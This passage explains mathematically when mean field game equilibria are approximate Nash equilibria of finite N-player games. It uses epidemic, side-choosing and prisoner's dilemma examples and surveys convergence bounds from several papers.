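Real populations are finite, but the game with N players is much harder to solve directly than the infinite game. Researchers therefore solve the infinite game, whose equilibrium policy is usually almost an equilibrium of the N-player game. The usual claim is that if all N players use a mean field equilibrium policy π, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching to another policy, and ε goes to zero as N grows.

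Write J_N(π'; π) for the expected return of a player who uses π' while the other N − 1 players use π. The claim is then that, for every π',

J_N(π'; π) ≤ J_N(π; π) + ε.

### Why the claim holds

The proof is easiest when the transitions do not depend on the population. If each player then chooses actions using only the time and its own state, the players do not affect one another's movements, so their states are independent at every time. By the law of large numbers, the share of players in each state is close to μ_t(s) when N is large. A deviating player shifts each share by at most 1/N, so if the reward is continuous in the distribution, that player earns almost what it would earn against the flow μ.

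Let δ be the largest resulting error in the return of any policy. Then

J_N(π'; π) ≤ J(π'; μ) + δ ≤ J(π; μ) + δ ≤ J_N(π; π) + 2δ.

The middle inequality holds because π is a best response to μ. The other two come from replacing the finite population with the flow and back. So the claim holds with ε = 2δ.

When the transitions depend on the population, the players' states are no longer independent. If unusually many players are infected at time 0, everyone who goes out faces a higher risk. But given everyone's current state and action, their next states are independent, so the law of large numbers still applies at each step. Because the kernel is continuous, a small error at one step leads to only a small error at the next, as with the lone deviator in the section on transitions.

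### Sampling error in the epidemic game

In the epidemic game, each player starts infected with probability 0.6, so the infected share of N players initially has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / N), which is 0.155 for ten players and 0.0155 for a thousand. With ten players, four or eight will often be infected instead of six.

The average return is much less sensitive. With γ = 1, the equilibrium policy is to distance at time 0 and go out afterwards:

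| | 10 players | 1,000 players | Infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the infected share at time 0 | 0.155 | 0.0155 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the resulting risk | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Return if everyone uses the equilibrium policy | −1.6916 | −1.7111 | −1.7113 |

The error in the return is 0.197/N, so it shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is proportional to 1/√N. The effects of high and low infected shares cancel out on average because the infection risk is proportional to the share. The remaining error arises because a healthy player cannot catch the disease from itself. In a group of ten where each of the other nine players is infected with probability 0.6, a healthy player faces an average of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 infected players, or 54% of the group.

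An agent here gains nothing by deviating when N is at least 4, provided it uses only the time and its own state. Going out at time 0 is worse than distancing by 0.161 in the infinite game, and a small error in the risk doesn't change which is better.

The margin disappears in the mixed equilibrium at γ = 0.85, where susceptible agents are indifferent at time 0 and about 29% of them distance. With ten players, the lower risk makes going out better than distancing by 0.036. A player who always goes out gains only 0.0041 on average over the equilibrium policy, because it starts susceptible 40% of the time and would usually have gone out anyway. With a thousand players, the average gain is about 0.00004.

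A player who can see how many others are infected can gain more. With γ = 1 again, suppose that one of ten players sees the count while the other nine follow the equilibrium policy. If the player is healthy at time 0 and at most four others are infected, which happens 27% of the time, it does better to go out. If it is healthy at time 1 and seven or more others are infected, it does better to distance. This information raises its return by about 0.0095. With a thousand players, the infected share at time 0 would have to fall below 42.3% to change the decision, which is more than eleven standard deviations below its mean, so the information adds almost nothing to the player's return.

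### What the theorems assume

Saldi and colleagues prove the claim for discounted games with an infinite horizon. The transitions may depend on the population, the states may be continuous and the costs may be unbounded. To allow this, they assume that the costs and transition probabilities change gradually with the distribution, by an amount bounded uniformly over states and actions, and that the population does not drift to extreme states too quickly.

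They also assume that the equilibrium policy is continuous, meaning that agents in nearby states choose actions with similar probabilities. Unlike the other conditions, this one concerns the solution, so one may have to solve the game before checking it. The condition holds automatically when there are finitely many states. The epidemic game therefore fits their theorem once we make time part of the state, set all costs after time T to zero and rescale the earlier costs to cancel the discounting.

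Guo and Laurière prove a simpler version for finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon. Their theorem covers only the easy case of the proof above, which excludes the epidemic game. But it allows rewards to depend on the joint distribution of states and actions, so it covers games such as choosing a spot on the beach.

| | Saldi and colleagues | Guo and Laurière | Yardim and colleagues |
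|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | infinite, discounted | finite | finite |
| States | finite or continuous | finite | finite |
| Transitions | may depend on the population | must not depend on the population | may depend on the population |
| Agents interact through | states | states and actions | states |
| Deviations | time and own state | time and own state | time and own state |
| Number of players needed | unspecified | unspecified | explicit bound |

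In all three theorems the deviator can use only the time and its own state, so none of them covers a player who reacts to the number of infected agents. Saldi and colleagues first define a Nash equilibrium for policies that can use the whole history of the population distribution, but then compare only policies that use the time and the agent's own state, because there is no general theory of equilibria with the fuller information. With infinitely many agents, this restriction does not lower the best return a deviator can get, because the path of the population distribution is known in advance.

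Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games: Existence of Equilibria and Convergence*, also prove that mean field equilibria are approximate equilibria of games with finitely many players. They cover finite and infinite horizons in both discrete and continuous time, and allow transitions that depend on the population.

### How the error grows with the horizon

A theorem that guarantees a small ε for large enough N is of little use if the required N is larger than any real population. Yardim and colleagues therefore derive an explicit bound for games with H steps, where H = T + 1 in the notation used so far. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that rewards and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to the change in the distribution (Lipschitz continuity).

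Their bound depends on a number L that measures how strongly the population's dynamics amplify differences. If two populations with slightly different distributions follow the same policy for one step, the distance between them grows by at most a factor of L. Let e_t be the expected distance between the empirical distribution and μ_t. Each step passes on the old error, multiplied by at most L, and adds fresh sampling error:

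e_{t+1} ≤ L e_t + c/√N,

where c depends on the number of states. Starting from e_0 ≤ c/√N, this gives

e_t ≤ (1 + L + L² + ... + L^t) × c/√N.

The error affects a player's return in two ways. It changes the reward at each step directly. It also changes the player's transition probabilities, so the player's own law drifts away from its law in the infinite game, and this drift accumulates over time. Summing both effects over all steps gives a bound on ε of order

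H² (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L) √N).

If L is below 1, the fraction (1 − L^H)/(1 − L) stays below 1/(1 − L) for every horizon H, so the bound grows like H²/√N. Doubling the horizon then requires up to 16 times as many players for the same accuracy. If L = 1, the fraction becomes H and the bound grows like H³/√N, so doubling the horizon requires up to 64 times as many. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon.

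### A game in which the approximation fails

Yardim and colleagues also construct a game in which this kind of error occurs. Each player is on the left or the right, and the game alternates between steps where players choose and steps where they receive rewards.

At even steps, each player chooses action A or B. The choice does not change the player's side, but it becomes part of the state, which gives four further states: left with A, left with B, right with A and right with B.

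At odd steps, a player receives a reward of 1 if they are on the larger side and their recorded choice is A, or if they are on the smaller side and their recorded choice is B. Otherwise, the reward is the size of the smaller side divided by the size of the larger. For example, if 60% of players are on the left, a player on the left gets 1 for A and 0.67 for B. If the sides are equal, the reward is 1 for either choice.

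Then everyone is placed on a side again. If a share x of the players was on the left, each player independently goes to the left with probability

1/2 + 8 (x − 1/2),

cut off at 0 and 1. A lead of one percentage point therefore becomes an expected lead of eight points, where the lead is the excess over 50%. Above 56.25%, everyone goes to the left.

Two small extra rewards make the equilibrium unique. One favours the action, A or B, that fewer players on the same side have chosen. The other favours B at odd steps, when the action has no other effect.

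In the infinite population, half of the agents start on each side, and the shares stay at exactly one half whatever the agents do. Both bets then always give a reward of 1, so only the small extra rewards matter. In the unique equilibrium, agents choose A and B with probability one half each at even steps and choose B at odd steps.

With finitely many players, the split at the start is almost never exactly even. The table follows a population whose initial lead is one standard deviation, ignoring any further chance variation:

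| Step | Share on the left, 1,000 players | Share on the left, 1,000,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.6% | 50.05% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 53.2% |
| 6 | 100% | 75.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Once all players are on the same side, they move together forever. The reward is then always 1 for action A and 0 for B. A player who follows the mean field equilibrium policy still chooses between them at random and receives one half on average, while a player who always chooses A receives 1. In a game of 100 steps with 1,000 players, rewards are given 50 times, and the deviator typically gains about 24 points, nearly half of the maximum total.

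The gain grows in proportion to H, and adding players only delays this growth. In this calculation, a population 64 times as large delays the split by two steps. Yardim and colleagues prove that the gain is of order H unless N is at least of order 2^H, which is about 10^15 for 50 steps. Because the constants in their proof are conservative, it guarantees a positive gain with 1,000 players only for games longer than about 100 steps, although the two sides usually merge within the first few.

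Yardim and colleagues note that, in the finite game, some policy that does not change over time has a small average exploitability per step when the horizon is long. For instance, if everyone always chooses A, each player receives close to the maximum reward once the sides have merged. The mean field equilibrium is a different policy because a perfectly even split is permanent in the mean field model.

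### When amplification is harmless

The construction is a worst case that starts the population exactly at an unstable balance and multiplies every deviation by eight. If the transitions do not depend on the population, as in the concert room, L is at most 1, because an ordinary Markov chain never moves two distributions further apart. The players' states are then independent, so sampling errors do not accumulate, and the error in the return is at most proportional to H/√N.

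The epidemic game lies in between. When a fraction q of the susceptible agents goes out, a small difference in the infected share i is multiplied by

0.7 + 0.81 q (1 − 2i)

at the next step. This is largest when nobody is infected and everyone goes out, where it equals 1.51, so L = 1.51. With 50 steps, the bound is then of order 4 × 10^12 / √N, and pushing it below 1 would take around 10^25 players.

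The bound uses the worst value of the multiplier at every step, but the population is rarely near the worst case. At an infected share of 60%, the multiplier is 0.54 if everyone goes out and 0.7 if everyone distances. If everyone goes out, the infected share settles near 63%, where the multiplier is 0.49. With 1,000 players, the standard deviation of the infected share settles at about 1.7 percentage points and stays there for a very long time.

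Early in an outbreak, the amplification does matter. Suppose each agent is infected with probability 1% at the start and γ = 0.5, so everyone always goes out and the infected share of an infinite population rises towards 63%. With 100 agents, there is a 37% chance that nobody is infected at the start, in which case nobody ever falls ill. Other outbreaks die out early, so the disease disappears in nearly half of all cases. With 1,000 agents, it disappears less than 0.1% of the time.

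Going out is still the best policy in this example, so the equilibrium policy remains an equilibrium with 100 players. The approximation theorems concern each player's incentive to deviate. A health authority could not rely on the mean field flow to forecast a single outbreak in a village, even though the model would predict the villagers' behaviour correctly.

The error ε in the stationary formulation similarly depends on whether the population's dynamics amplify differences. Yardim and colleagues show that if they never do, ε is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³ √N), so halving this bound takes four times as many players. Without this condition, they construct games in which the error shrinks no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)) for discount factors above about 0.71. Halving an error that shrinks at this rate takes almost 100 times as many players at γ = 0.9 and about 6 × 10^20 times as many at γ =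 0.99.

In smoother games, the gain from deviating can shrink faster than 1/√N. *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (2019) describes a 2014 result for continuous time in which the gain shrinks like 1/N under several assumptions. The gain also shrinks like 1/N in the epidemic game at γ = 0.85. With continuous states, guarantees can be much weaker. Yardim and colleagues cite a rate of N^(−1/(d+4)) for a class of continuous-time games with d-dimensional states. In three dimensions, halving that bound takes 2^7 = 128 times as many players.

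### Do equilibria of finite games converge?

So far, we have started from a mean field equilibrium and asked how well it works with N players. One can also take an equilibrium of each N-player game and ask whether these approach a mean field equilibrium as N grows. Guo and Laurière concentrate on the first question, since a favorable answer justifies solving the mean field game and does not require finding an exact equilibrium of the finite game. The second question matters for knowing whether the mean field game misses some outcomes of the N-player games.

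The mean field limit can miss some equilibria of the finite game. Doncel and colleagues prove convergence within a class of strategies, but they also give examples of equilibria outside it that do not converge to any mean field equilibrium. Their examples rely on retaliation, in which players notice that someone has deviated and punish it. This cannot happen in an infinite population, because one agent's deviation does not change the distribution and so nobody can react to it.

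For example, suppose N players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, each receiving its average payoff against the others. Everyone stays silent until somebody confesses, after which everyone confesses forever. Staying silent gives a player −1 in every round, while confessing gives 0 once and −3 in every later round. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ of at least 1/3, confessing does not increase a player's return, so this is an equilibrium for every N. At γ = 0.9, each player's return is −10.

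In the mean field game, an agent who confesses gains 1 and nobody notices, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to confess in every round, with a return of −30. The return in the finite games stays at −10 however large N is, so it does not converge to the mean field value. Such finite-game equilibria are examples of the folk theorem, by which threats in repeated games can sustain many outcomes that are not equilibria of a single round. Doncel and colleagues conclude that the theorem does not carry over to the mean field limit.

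The threat in this example fails if the players know which round is last. Everyone confesses in that round whatever happened before, so the others can't punish a player for confessing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Retaliation is still possible in some games with a finite horizon. Suppose the players play the dilemma once and then each choose between two meeting places. A player at the good place receives 3 times the share of players there, and a player at the bad place receives the share of players there. Everyone going to the good place is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the bad place if there are at least three players.

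The players can therefore agree to stay silent and then meet at the good place, or at the bad one if anybody confesses. A player who confesses gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. Under this agreement, each player's total return is −1 + 3 = 2 for every N ≥ 3. In the mean field game, everyone confesses in the first round, and the best possible total return is −3 + 3 = 0.

Such equilibria only work if players can detect a single deviation in a large crowd. If each of 1,000 players confessed by mistake with probability 10%, the number of confessions would have a standard deviation of about 9.5, so one more would be practically impossible to detect. The players would have to tolerate some confessions, and each could then confess with little risk of triggering the punishment. The mean field prediction is therefore more plausible for large populations with noisy information than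 for small groups who watch one another closely.

Researchers have studied convergence in more detail in continuous time. *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games* (2017) cites work by Cecchin and Pelino on finite-state games in which each player may respond to the current states of all the others.

### Bounds that hold for every player

The usual guarantee bounds the expected gain from deviating, averaged over the player's starting state, so a few players could still gain a lot by deviating. If one player in a thousand could gain 10 and the rest nothing, the average gain would be 0.01.

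Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, prove bounds that hold uniformly over all players and starting states, for a one-period model and for a continuous-time model in which players do not control the random noise. They note that a uniform bound adds nothing when the state space is compact, as it is in any game with finitely many states. In the epidemic game, for example, a player starts susceptible with probability 0.4, so a susceptible player's gain is at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the average gain. At γ = 0.85 with ten players, a susceptible player's gain is 0.010 and the average gain is 0.0041.

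The difference matters when states are unbounded, as with wealth. Djete and Touzi obtain the uniform bound under a strong condition on how the game responds to the population. The condition uses a distance between distributions that limits the effect of any one agent, so one player among n shifts the distribution by at most 1/n, however rich that player becomes.

Under a more common condition, an agent's influence can grow with its distance from the rest. The uniform bound then covers only agents whose starting states lie within a distance n^δ of the origin, for a suitable power δ. This region expands as the number of agents n grows and eventually includes almost all of them, but not the most extreme ones.

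Other recent work relaxes the assumption that all players follow the same rules. Guo and Laurière cite a 2025 paper in which Cont and Hu prove approximation results for heterogeneous games, including rates of convergence.
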